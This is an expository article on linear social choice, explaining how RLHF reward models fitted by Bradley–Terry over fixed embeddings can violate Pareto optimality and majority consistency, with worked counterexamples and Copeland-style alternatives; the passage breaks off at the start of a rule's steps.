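# Linear Social Choice: Voting Axioms When Candidates Are Described by Features

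## Scoring candidates by their features: the linear social choice model

Linear social choice is a branch of voting theory in which each candidate has a known list of numbers, called its features, and the collective ranking must order candidates by a weighted sum of those numbers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) named the field and proved its first theorems in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They wanted to understand reward models, the scoring functions that AI developers fit to human judgements and then use to train language models. They used tools from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences can be combined into one decision. Social choice theorists assess voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a sensible rule should meet for every possible set of votes. One such axiom is that a rule must not overturn a unanimous preference.

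In classical social choice, a voting rule takes each voter's ranking of a fixed list of candidates and may return any ranking of that list. In linear social choice, each candidate also has a position in a feature space, and the rule may return only rankings produced by some weighted sum of the features. Long-established results in voting theory need new proofs in this setting, and some no longer hold.

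### From pairwise comparisons to a reward

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to shape a language model's behaviour after its initial training. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to many of these choices. The model is a function r that gives any prompt–response pair a number, its reward. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

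The usual recipe for the fit is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal rewards mean an even chance. If *a*'s reward is higher by 1, *a* wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Developers pick the *r* that makes the recorded choices most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared judgement. When annotators disagree because they hold different values, there is no shared judgement to recover. Fitting *r* then acts as a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one, and determines whose preference prevails.

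An ordinary election among the responses that annotators have compared would be of little use, because a language model keeps generating new text, and almost none of it was on the ballot. Halpern and colleagues list three directions in which a reward model has to generalise: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people's preferences over responses depend on the prompt, and nobody can list every prompt. If each judged response had its own separate score, unjudged responses would have none. The reward therefore has to be a function of features that both old and new responses have, so fitting it to judgments of some responses also changes the scores of others.

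### A linear head on a fixed embedding

A language model already computes such a description. As it reads a prompt and a response, it produces a long vector of numbers at every token, called the hidden state. The most common reward model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is a language model with a small linear head that converts the hidden state at the last real token into a single score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes this reward as the hidden vector, with d entries, times a d × 1 matrix of weights. The last step of a standard reward model is thus a weighted sum of features.

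If developers freeze everything below the head, the reward model is linear in a fixed embedding. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumed a reward of this form before Ge and colleagues did. Its feature map comes from removing the last layer of a pre-trained language model.

Working systems of this kind exist too. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, averaged the hidden states of one intermediate layer over the response tokens, and took a weighted sum of the result. In the smallest version, they trained only the 2,048 weights of that sum. They used the Bradley–Terry loss and no human annotators. Each training pair set a caption from the web against an altered copy, for instance with a red fence turned blue. The largest version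 matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three benchmarks for judging responses. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) uses a mixed design, first adapting the language model to preference data, then freezing it and training five linear probes on its features, one for each dimension of quality.

Most reward models train the feature map as well as the linear head. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, could also adjust the feature map during reward learning, and say that they hold it fixed to simplify the analysis. Halpern and colleagues likewise call the linear model an analytically convenient special case. But if joint training reaches a minimum of the loss, the final head is still the best linear reward for the final feature map, so the linear model describes that head correctly. The linear model leaves out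 how training can rearrange the candidates by changing the feature map.

### The model and its geometry

Ge and colleagues start from a set of m candidates. A candidate is a prompt paired with one response. The embedding gives each candidate c a feature vector x(c) of d numbers, and no two candidates share the same vector. A parameter vector θ, also of d numbers, defines a linear reward through the inner product

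r(c) = θ · x(c)

and ranks the candidates from the highest reward to the lowest. There are n voters. A voter is any source of preferences over candidates, usually a human annotator, though a written principle that favours some responses over others can fill the role. Every voter has a parameter vector of their own, which the rule never sees, and submits the complete ranking that this vector produces. The collection of all the rankings is the profile. (That human preferences really are linear in an embedding is a strong assumption, and a later section takes it up.) A rule in this setting takes a profile and returns one ranking, which must be feasible: some θ has to produce it without ties.

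Complete rankings are an idealisation, since real annotators each answer a few comparisons and never rank thousands of responses. This is harmless for negative results, because missing data cannot explain why a rule fails when it has complete rankings. It matters more for positive results, and Ge and colleagues suggest sampling voters or inferring each voter's ranking from a few answers.

Suppose d is 2, with candidate a at (2, 1), b at (1, 2) and c at (0, 0). Each parameter vector θ is then a point in a separate plane, the parameter space. Candidates a and b tie on the line θ1 = θ2, and a has the higher reward where θ1 > θ2. Candidates a and c tie where 2θ1 + θ2 = 0, and b and c tie where θ1 + 2θ2 = 0. These three lines through the origin cut the plane into six wedges, and all the parameter vectors within a wedge give the same ranking. With θ = (1, 0), the rewards of a, b and c are 2, 1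 and 0. With θ = (1, −1), they are 1, −1 and 0, so c overtakes b. Each of the six possible rankings of three candidates has its own wedge, so linearity rules out none of them in this example.

We can add a fourth candidate, e, at (1, 1), the centre of the triangle. Its reward is θ1 + θ2, which is always the average of the other three rewards, so no linear reward can put e first or last. Only the 12 rankings with e in second or third place are feasible, out of 24. This holds even if no voter has compared e with anything, because e's position relative to the other candidates determines which places a linear reward can give it.

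The same geometry holds in any dimension. For each pair of candidates a and b, the parameter vectors that give them equal rewards form a hyperplane perpendicular to x(a) − x(b). A ranking of all the candidates corresponds to one side of each hyperplane, and the parameter vectors that lie on all of those sides form a cone, because multiplying θ by a positive number changes the size of the rewards but not their order. A ranking is feasible exactly when its cone has a nonempty interior.

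### Counting the feasible rankings

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three candidates at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Only two of their six rankings are possible under the linear model. A positive θ ranks the candidates from right to left and a negative θ ranks them from left to right, so the middle candidate is second either way.

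Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, found the general count long before anyone trained a reward model, with an art judge in mind who ranks n paintings by a weighted average of d attributes. Write Q(n, d) for the number of feasible rankings of n points in general position in d dimensions. Then

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1)

with Q(n, 1) = 2 and Q(2, d) = 2. The proof adds one point at a time. A new point brings n new hyperplanes, one for its tie with each old point. Every new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the old hyperplanes divide it into Q(n, d − 1) pieces, each of which splits one existing cone in two. The new hyperplanes do not interfere with one another. If θ makes the new point tie with i and also with k, then i and k tie as well, so two new hyperplanes can meet only on an old one.

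In the plane, the recurrence gives 2 + 2·2 = 6 rankings of three points, 6 + 3·2 = 12 of four, and 12 + 4·2 = 20 of five, out of the 120 possible rankings of five points.

| Candidates | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 | 720 |

Every ranking is feasible when there are at most d + 1 candidates in general position. With more candidates, the feasible share shrinks. Cover shows that a random ranking is as likely to be feasible as n − 2 coin flips are to give at most d − 1 tails, where the coins land heads with probability 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. Nearly all of these coins are much more likely to land tails, so a random ranking is almost never feasible once n is much larger than d. Ten points in the plane have 90 feasible rankings out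 of more than 3.6 million.

Cover's definition of general position requires that no three points lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. This is not quite enough to guarantee the right number of wedges. The four corners of a square meet the condition, but opposite sides of the square are parallel, so two pairs of candidates share one tie line and two other pairs share another. This leaves four distinct lines, which make 8 wedges instead of 12. In the plane, the count is right when no two of the lines joining pairs of points are parallel. Higher dimensions need a similar condition.

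The restriction matters for embeddings of realistic size because there are so many candidates. With 2,048 features, any ranking of up to 2,049 candidates in general position is feasible, which is far more than the responses anyone collects for a single prompt. But the same θ must score the responses to every prompt. Li and colleagues drew on a bank of 22,000 training pairs, and the responses a deployed model might produce have no practical limit.

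Nobody needs to map the cones to find out whether a particular ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues use a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. For a ranking that places c1 above c2, c2 above c3 and so on, the program looks for a θ with

r(c1) ≥ r(c2) + 1, r(c2) ≥ r(c3) + 1, …, r(c(m−1)) ≥ r(cm) + 1

This gives m − 1 inequalities in d unknowns, because the order of neighbours implies the order of all other pairs. The 1 on the right-hand side rules out θ = 0. If the constraints were only r(a) ≥ r(b), θ = 0 would satisfy them by making all rewards equal, and every ranking would pass the test. Any positive number could replace the 1, because a θ that produces the ranking without ties can be scaled up to meet any margin.

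Suppose the candidates at 0, 1 and 2 are called a, b and c. For the ranking b, c, a, the program has the constraints θ ≥ 2θ + 1 and 2θ ≥ 0 + 1. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 0 ≥ 3, so no θ exists. The test also works on a partial list of comparisons, such as "a above b, and c above e", and returns a suitable θ whenever there is one. Voting rules that have to meet particular constraints can therefore use it as a step.

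### Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency

Two axioms run through the whole subject. Write n(a, b) for the number of voters who rank a above b.

Pareto optimality (PO): if n(a, b) = n, so that every voter prefers a to b, then the output ranks a above b.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires that if a feasible ranking agrees with a strict majority of voters on every pair of candidates, the rule outputs that ranking.

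PO is a very weak requirement, and every standard voting rule satisfies it in the classical setting. It can also always be satisfied in the linear model, because any single voter's ranking is feasible by assumption and respects every unanimous preference. A rule that copied the first voter's ranking would therefore satisfy PO. Such a rule would be a dictatorship and a poor rule, but it shows that the geometry of the candidates never forces a rule to violate PO.

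PMC requires more but applies less often. Majorities can form a Condorcet cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, and no ranking agrees with all three. At most one ranking can match the majority on every pair, so when PMC applies, it fully determines the rule's output.

The definition includes the word "feasible" because voters with linear preferences can produce a majority ranking that no linear reward matches, a situation that does not arise in classical voting theory. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven candidates in three dimensions. Six sit one unit from the origin, in the positive and negative direction along each axis. The seventh, s, sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Each of three voters cares mostly about a different axis and slightly about the other two, so each ranks the positive candidate on their favourite axis first and s second. Against any of the other six, s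 wins at least two of the three votes. The remaining majorities are also consistent, so there is a complete majority ranking with s on top. No linear reward can rank s first, because the reward of s is a quarter of θ1 + θ2 + θ3, which is at most three quarters of the largest entry of θ in absolute value, and one of the six outer candidates has a reward equal to that largest absolute value. Like the point at the centre of the triangle, s lies inside the shape that the others span. PMC therefore does not require a rule to reproduce this majority ranking.

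### Loss-based rules and the Borda baseline

To judge current practice by these axioms, Ge and colleagues describe it as a family of voting rules. A loss-based rule picks the θ that minimises

L(θ) = Σ n(a, b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of distinct candidates and ℓ is a penalty function. Each voter who prefers a to b adds one penalty, whose size depends on how far the reward of b exceeds that of a. The choice ℓ(x) = ln(1 + exp(x)) is the Bradley–Terry loss, and minimising it is the same as maximising the probability of the recorded choices. Its penalty is 0.69 when the two rewards tie, 2.13 when the reward puts the losing candidate ahead by 2, and 0.13 when it puts the winning candidate ahead by 2. The last figure is small but not zero. The loss keeps falling as the margin on a correct comparison widens, so a fit can gain by stretching comparisons that it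 already gets right.

For the same reason, a best θ may not exist. If there is only one voter and θ reproduces their ranking, doubling θ always lowers the loss, and repeated doubling brings it ever closer to zero without reaching it. Ge and colleagues therefore let the rule return any feasible ranking whose parameter vectors can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its infimum.

Without the linear restriction, when each candidate can have any score, Bradley–Terry ranks candidates exactly as the Borda rule does. This eighteenth-century voting rule ranks candidates by Borda count, which is a candidate's average share of the vote in head-to-head contests with the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the equivalence in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a unique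 optimum. The underlying identity is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo.

Their proof uses the fact that, at the optimum, a small change in the score of candidate y must leave the loss unchanged. This implies that y's predicted average win rate over all opponents equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. If each candidate counts as tying with itself, the predicted average is the same increasing function of the score for every candidate, so a candidate with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

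Suppose three of five voters rank the candidates a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. Candidate a averages 60% of the vote, with 60% against each rival. Candidate b averages 70%, with 40% against a and 100% against c. Candidate c averages 20%, with 40% against a and 0% against b. Fitting free Bradley–Terry scores, with c fixed at zero, gives about 1.55 for b and 1.24 for a, so the fitted ranking is b, a, c, the same as the Borda ranking. This violates PMC, because majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, which makes the majority ranking a, b, c. The fit does respect the only unanimous preference, b over c.

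That last part holds in general. If every voter prefers y to z, then any voter who ranks z above some third candidate ranks y above it too, so y does at least as well as z against everyone else and wins their direct contest outright. Its Borda count must be higher. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, reached a closely related result by another route, which covers a broad class of models besides Bradley–Terry and allows some pairs to have more comparisons than others. Suppose the fit gave z a higher score than y although y does better in the data against z and against every other candidate. Exchange the two scores and leave the rest alone. The new scores make the data strictly more probable, so the old ones were not optimal. (An optimum with finite scores has to exist for this. It does when, within every group of candidates that comparisons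 connect, a chain of recorded wins leads from any candidate to any other.)

With free scores, Bradley–Terry already fails PMC but satisfies PO. When the three candidates of the example are at (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0), a linear reward with θ = (0.31, 0.62) reproduces the free scores to within rounding. It also gives the unjudged candidate e at (1, 1) a reward of 0.93, between those of a and c. The linear reward can match the free scores here because there are only three candidates in two dimensions. With more than d + 1 candidates, the Borda ranking may not be feasible, and the exchange argument fails because no setting of θ swaps the rewards of y and z while leaving all the others unchanged. Any change to θ that raises y's reward also changes the rewards of other candidates, and the added loss on those comparisons can outweigh the reduction in loss on the unanimous one. Ge and colleagues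 prove that Bradley–Terry with a linear reward can violate PO in this way.

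## Six candidates on which the best-fitting linear reward reverses a unanimous preference

The failure is not peculiar to Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues prove it for nearly every convex penalty in common use, as Theorem 3.1 of their paper:

Let ℓ be a nonnegative loss with inf ℓ(x) < ℓ(0). If ℓ is convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex, then any rule that minimises ℓ over linear rewards fails both PO and PMC.

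The argument x is the losing candidate's reward minus the winning candidate's, so x = 0 is a tie. The first condition means that some gap between the two rewards gives a lower loss than a tie. It excludes losses such as max(0, x), which is already zero at a tie. Under that loss, θ = 0 is optimal for every profile and ties all the candidates, so the rule could return any ranking. Convexity means that each unit increase in x adds at least as much to the loss as the previous one. Ge and colleagues consider only convex losses because these are the practical ones to optimise.

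The Bradley–Terry loss, the exponential loss exp(x) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + x) all meet the conditions. The second alternative, strict convexity, also includes losses such as (1 + x)², which rise again when a correct margin grows too wide. As usual in social choice, "fails" means that for each such loss, the rule breaks the axiom on at least one profile. The theorem gives no estimate of how common those profiles are.

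The proof builds one such profile, with six candidates in two dimensions. For Bradley–Terry, a reader can work out all of it by hand or with a calculator.

### Three candidates and a split vote

Candidate a is at (2, 1), b is at (1, 1) and c is at (0, 0). Two of three voters rank them a, b, c, and the third ranks them c, b, a, so the voters split two to one on every pair.

Take a pair on which the majority prefers the first candidate, and let u be the first candidate's reward minus the second's. Averaged over the three voters, the Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is

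g(u) = (2/3) · ln(1 + exp(−u)) + (1/3) · ln(1 + exp(u))

The slope of the loss is σ(u) − 2/3, where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the predicted probability that the first candidate wins. The loss is lowest where this prediction equals the actual vote share of two thirds, at u = ln 2 (about 0.69). A wider gap raises the loss because the dissenting voter's penalty grows faster than the other two voters' combined penalty shrinks.

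With θ = (θ1, θ2), the three gaps are θ1 between a and b, θ1 + θ2 between b and c, and 2θ1 + θ2 between a and c. They cannot all equal 0.69, since the third is the sum of the other two. Because g is convex, the loss for any given gap between a and c is smallest when b is halfway between them. Then θ1 = θ1 + θ2, so θ2 = 0.

The optimum is therefore θ = (t, 0) for some t, with a loss of 2g(t) + g(2t). Setting the slope to zero gives

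σ(t) + σ(2t) = 4/3

and t is about 0.468. This reward predicts that a beats b 61.5% of the time, b beats c 61.5% of the time, and a beats c 71.8% of the time. The first two figures are below the true 66.7% and the last is above it.

So far, the fitted ranking matches the majority's. But the fitted reward gives the second feature zero weight because of how three disputed comparisons balance out.

### Adding the copies

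Now give each candidate a near-copy, displaced by a small distance that depends on two positive numbers, ε and δ:

- a′ at (2 − ε, 1)
- b′ at (1 − ε, 1)
- c′ at (−ε, δε)

The two majority voters rank the six candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The third voter ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a, disagreeing with the other two on 14 of the 15 pairs. On the remaining pair, all three prefer c′ to c.

If ε were zero, each copy would have the same features as its original. Every comparison among a, b and c would then appear four times, once for each combination of original and copy, and the three comparisons of a candidate with its own copy would be ties for any θ. The new loss would be four times the old loss plus a constant, so the optimum would still be (t, 0). Ge and colleagues show that the optimum cannot jump when ε moves slightly away from zero, so for small ε the best θ stays close to (t, 0). At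 (t, 0) the reward of c′ is −tε and the reward of c is 0, so the fit ranks c above c′ even though every voter prefers c′.

The displacement does not have to be tiny. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, c′ is at (−0.1, 0.05), and minimising the full loss over all 15 pairs gives θ of about (0.42, 0.09).

| Candidate | Position | Two majority voters, θ = (1, 4) | Third voter, θ = (−1, 0) | Bradley–Terry fit |
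|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same table shows that the fit fails PMC. Two of the three voters share a ranking, so that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. It is feasible because (1, 4) produces it. PMC therefore requires the rule to return a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, but the fit returns this ranking with c and c′ swapped, which violates both axioms.

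Respecting the unanimous preference would have raised the total loss by only 0.3%. The best linear reward that scores c′ at least as high as c is about (0.22, 0.44). Compared with that reward, the best-fitting one has a loss per voter that is 0.019 higher on the unanimous pair but 0.051 lower on the 14 disputed pairs combined, so its total loss is lower.

The reversal would not have occurred if each candidate's score could be set freely instead of being a linear function of its features. Against the other five candidates, c′ averages 47% of the vote and c averages 27%, so the Borda ranking puts c′ above c, and the unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit therefore does too.

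The reversal is worth taking seriously for two reasons, even though c and c′ are close together and their fitted rewards differ by only 0.04. First, Halpern and colleagues point out that later training can magnify small errors in reward. In the idealised version of that training, a response's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(β · reward), where β sets how hard the developers push towards high rewards. A gap of 0.04 multiplies the odds in favour of c by about 1.5 at β = 10 and by more than 40 at β = 100. Second, a linear reward ranks all pairs separated in the same direction the same way. A new response at (−2, 1) lies in the same direction from c as c′ does, but 20 times further away. All three voters would prefer it to c, but the fitted reward scores it 0.76 lower.

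### A wrong vector in the published proof

The table gives the majority voters the parameter vector (1, 4), but the proof by Ge and colleagues gives them (1, 1). A footnote lists the resulting reward of c′ as (1 − δ)ε, which has the wrong sign. The inner product of (1, 1) and (−ε, δε) is −ε + δε, or −(1 − δ)ε, which is negative whenever δ is below 1 and equals −0.05 in the numerical example. Voters with this vector would rank c above c′, so there would be no unanimous preference to reverse, and the fit would agree with the majority about that pair.

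Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) repeat the vector (1, 1) when they retell the construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Nasipuri and colleagues noted in October 2026 that the proof contains an incorrect parameter vector and that the proof works once the vector is corrected.

The correction is short. A voter ranks c′ above c exactly when −θ1 + δθ2 is positive, so the second coordinate has to exceed θ1/δ. The vector (1, 2/δ) does this, with these rewards:

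- a: 2 + 2/δ
- a′: 2 + 2/δ − ε
- b: 1 + 2/δ
- b′: 1 + 2/δ − ε
- c′: ε
- c: 0

They are in the required order for any ε below 1. With δ = 0.5 the vector is (1, 4), as in the table. The rest of the proof uses only the voters' rankings, not their vectors, so the theorem still holds.

For Bradley–Terry, another option is to keep (1, 1) and make δ larger than 1. The general proof needs a small δ because other losses may give the second feature a positive weight at the optimum, and a large δ could then put c′ back above c. Under Bradley–Terry that weight tends to zero as ε shrinks, so any fixed δ works once ε is small enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulated this version with δ = 2, ε = 0.01 and 60% of the voters in the majority group. The share of runs in which the Bradley–Terry fit violated the axioms rose with the amount of data. With 2,000 comparisons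 per pair, the fit violated both PO and PMC in all thirty runs. The simulated voters also made random errors, mostly on close pairs, so their recorded answers about c′ and c were mixed although their underlying preferences agreed. This makes the pair easier to misrank than in the theorem. Still, the simulation shows that collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix the problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy observe that copying a single point is enough, so the argument needs only four candidates. Without a′ and b′, the optimum tends to about (0.36, 0.17) as ε shrinks towards zero, which still puts c′ below c when δ is 0.5. Three candidates in the plane are too few unless they lie on a line, because a linear reward can match the free scores of three non-collinear points and so inherits PO.

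### Disputed comparisons as a budget

To explain why disagreement about a and b affects the order of c′ and c, Hollender and Kraiczy start with the length of θ. When all the voters submit the same feasible ranking, θ can grow without limit, and the loss approaches zero only if θ gets every comparison right, so no comparison has to be sacrificed for another.

A disputed comparison changes this because it contributes one penalty that falls as the gap widens and another that rises, and the second eventually rises faster than the first falls. With the example's two-to-one split, widening the gap beyond 0.69 increases the comparison's total penalty. When the disputed comparisons together cover every direction of the embedding, they limit the size of θ in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy call this an implicit norm constraint and compare it to a finite budget. Because the size of θ is limited,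 the fit makes θ larger in the directions that reduce the loss most.

Where that is depends on the length of each comparison, meaning the distance between the two candidates' feature vectors, and on how often comparisons in similar directions occur. A small change in θ changes the reward gap in proportion to this length, so a short comparison has little influence on θ even when the fit is badly wrong about it. The vector from c to c′ is 0.11 long, and the vector from c to a is twenty times as long, at 2.24. Only one of the 15 pairs supplies the unanimous comparison, whereas four pairs repeat each of the disputed comparisons among a, b and c almost exactly.

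The example makes it possible to measure the second effect. Suppose the data set contained the comparison of c′ with c several times for each appearance of every other pair. Four times would not be enough to put c′ on top. Five times would. (Hollender and Kraiczy take up the data themselves as a remedy, and show that PO returns under suitable assumptions when comparisons point evenly in all directions.)

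To separate the effect of a limit on θ from the effect of disagreement between voters, Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with one voter and require θ to have length one. In a numerical version, the voter's vector is (0.5, 1) and there are three new candidates, a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's rewards for them are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the voter ranks them a, c, b.

The differences between a and b and between a and c are large and lie almost entirely along the first feature. The difference between c and b is small, and ranking c above b requires θ2 to be larger than θ1. Because θ must have length one, raising θ2 means lowering θ1, which shrinks the reward gaps between a and the other two candidates. The best unit vector is about (0.998, 0.055), which has a total Bradley–Terry loss of 1.34 and wrongly ranks b above c. The voter's own vector, scaled to length one,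 has a loss of 1.68 although it ranks all three candidates correctly.

Even with one voter and no conflict, the fit reverses one of that voter's preferences, which it would not do without the limit on length. This example illustrates the cause but doesn't prove that the six-candidate case works the same way, because disputed comparisons limit θ softly and more in some directions than in others. We can still use this account to predict that preferences along short or uncommon directions are at risk, and to explain why the number of voters matters so little. Many training recipes impose a similar limit, even where annotators agree, by penalising large weights to prevent overfitting.

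Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PO can also fail for more complex rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks.

### How often is anyone unanimous?

A reader may still doubt that this matters in practice, because reward models learn from many annotators, who hardly ever agree completely. If each of 100 annotators independently has a 95% chance of preferring one response, they will all prefer it less than 1% of the time. An axiom that applies only to unanimous preferences would then almost never apply.

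Halpern and colleagues accept the premise but reject the conclusion. They think PO is worth studying because a unanimous vote is the strongest signal of consensus that voters can send, and a rule that can override it falls below a standard that every ordinary voting rule meets. On this view, PO is a diagnostic test. The mechanism behind the failure supports them, because it does not depend on unanimity. In the six-candidate example, minimizing the loss reverses a comparison on which the vote is three to nil. It would reverse the same comparison more readily at 95 to 5, because the reversal would add less to the loss.

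Unanimity is also less rare in small groups. Nasipuri and colleagues tested linear Bradley–Terry rewards on data from the *Habermas Machine*, a project in which language models wrote statements for groups of people deliberating about political questions. Five people ranked four statements on each question. The reported error rates imply that the five agreed on about a quarter of the pairs in the test. The linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of those unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the pairs with a majority but no unanimity. Real voters need not have linear preferences, so some of these reversals may be unavoidable for any linear reward, and the figures do not measure the theorem's effect alone. They do show that reversals of unanimous preferences occur outside constructed examples, at a low rate.

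Hollender and Kraiczy answer differently, by changing who the voters are. Some developers train on judgements made according to explicit principles. Anthropic had annotators compare responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its later method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles to guide the comparisons. Each principle can then count as a voter that prefers whichever response satisfies it better. With two or three such voters, unanimity is common, because many responses are both less helpful and more harmful than some alternative.

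The six-candidate profile fits this reading because it contains only two distinct rankings. Helpfulness can stand for the two majority voters, with twice the weight of harmlessness, which stands for the third. Response c′ is then both more helpful and more harmless than c, yet the fitted reward favours c. People can reasonably differ over how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and any reward model has to settle that question somehow. Favouring c is harder to excuse, because choosing c′ would sacrifice neither.

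This reading assumes that each principle is a direction in the embedding, so that a response's helpfulness, say, is a weighted sum of its features. Hollender and Kraiczy call this a simplifying assumption and base it on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that language models encode some high-level concepts approximately as directions in their internal space. They also argue that the assumption is more realistic for a single principle than for a person's preferences as a whole. Unanimity among principles also matters only if the list of principles is complete enough. If c′ were more helpful and more harmless than c but less honest, and honesty were not on the list, a reward that favoured c could be right by accident.

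## Copeland's voting rule rebuilt to output a linear reward

In the six-candidate example, the dissenting voter's penalties limited the size of θ, and the best θ of limited size got a unanimous comparison wrong. Ge and colleagues next tried a loss that leaves dissent out. It counts each pair of candidates once, in favour of whichever candidate the majority prefers:

L_maj(θ) = Σ ℓ(r(b) − r(a))

Here the sum runs over the pairs in which more than half of the voters prefer a to b, so a vote of 51 to 49 adds the same penalty as one of 100 to 0.

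Halpern and colleagues report that developers of prominent systems often already reduce the annotators' answers on each pair to a single majority label before fitting Bradley–Terry.

This change restores PMC. By Theorem 3.6 of Ge and colleagues' paper, any rule that minimises L_maj over linear rewards satisfies PMC if ℓ is nondecreasing and inf ℓ(x) < ℓ(0), even if ℓ is not convex. To see why, suppose some θ produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. Multiplying θ by a large number pushes every penalty in the sum towards the infimum of ℓ. Any other ranking has at least one pair the wrong way round, and the penalty on that pair is at least ℓ(0) however θ is scaled, so no other ranking can bring the loss close to its infimum.

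On the six candidates, the majority-based loss falls towards zero along (1, 4), (2, 8), (4, 16) and so on. The rule therefore returns the majority ranking, which places c′ above c, and both violations disappear.

### The same majorities with different unanimous preferences

The Copeland rule, proposed by A. H. Copeland in 1951, ranks candidates by how many rivals each beats by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the majority's choice in each pair gives the same ranking when each candidate's score can be set freely.

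In ordinary voting, the Copeland rule satisfies both PMC and PO. If some ranking of m candidates agrees with the majority on every pair, its top candidate beats m − 1 rivals, the next beats m − 2, and so on down to 0, so the scores reproduce the ranking, as PMC requires. For PO, suppose every voter prefers a to b. Any voter who prefers b to a third candidate also prefers a to that candidate, so a beats every candidate that b beats. Candidate a also beats b, so a has the higher score.

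The Copeland rule is majority-only because it uses only which candidate in each pair the majority prefers. The majority-based loss is also majority-only if it always breaks ties in the same way. Ge and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.7 that, in the linear model, every majority-only rule that must output a feasible ranking fails PO.

The proof requires a candidate that beats all others by majority vote but that no linear reward can rank first. The seven-candidate example in three dimensions had such a candidate, s, and Ge and colleagues add a fourth axis to it. Eight candidates are one unit from the origin, with p1 to p4 in the positive directions of the four axes and n1 to n4 in the negative directions. The ninth, s, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5), and for every θ at least one of the other eight has a higher reward.

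Ge and colleagues' profiles have five voters and a Condorcet cycle among p1 to p4, but a simpler version with three voters and no cycle also works. Each voter has a different favourite among p1 to p4 and ranks it first, followed by s, the other three positive candidates in numerical order, and then the negative candidates in the reverse order of their positive counterparts. For example, the vector (0.3, 1, 0.2, 0.1) gives p2 a reward of 1, s 0.32 and p1 0.3, and the full ranking is p2, s, p1, p3, p4, n4, n3, n1, n2.

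The three voters' favourites leave out one of the four positive candidates, which gives four possible profiles, one for each candidate left out. All four profiles have the same majority ranking, s, p1, p2, p3, p4, n4, n3, n2, n1, because a voter ranks a positive candidate above s, or above a lower-numbered positive candidate, only if it is that voter's favourite, and the other two voters then outvote that voter.

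A majority-only rule must therefore return the same feasible ranking for all four profiles, and that ranking puts some candidate above s. If that candidate is a negative candidate, the ranking contradicts a unanimous preference in every profile. If it is p1, the rule violates PO in the profile where p1 is nobody's favourite, because all three voters there rank s above p1. The same argument applies to p2, p3 and p4.

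These ballots need the fourth axis. For s to beat a positive candidate, fewer than half of the voters can have that candidate as their favourite. With only three positive candidates, leaving one out would split all the voters between the other two, so one of them would be the favourite of at least half.

The theorem is disappointing because a majority-only rule that satisfied PO would also satisfy PMC. Suppose a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. If all voters submitted this ranking, the majorities would be the same, and PO would require the rule to return it. A majority-only rule would then have to return it for the original profile too.

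With a linear reward, using majority labels fixes the six-candidate example but can still reverse a unanimous preference in other cases, because a unanimous vote and a narrow one produce the same label.

### Filling the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues keep Copeland's scores and add this missing information. They call their rule leximax Copeland subject to PO, or LCPO. It works as follows:

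1. For each pair of candidates, record which one the majority prefers and whether the vote is unanimous. Compute the Copeland scores.
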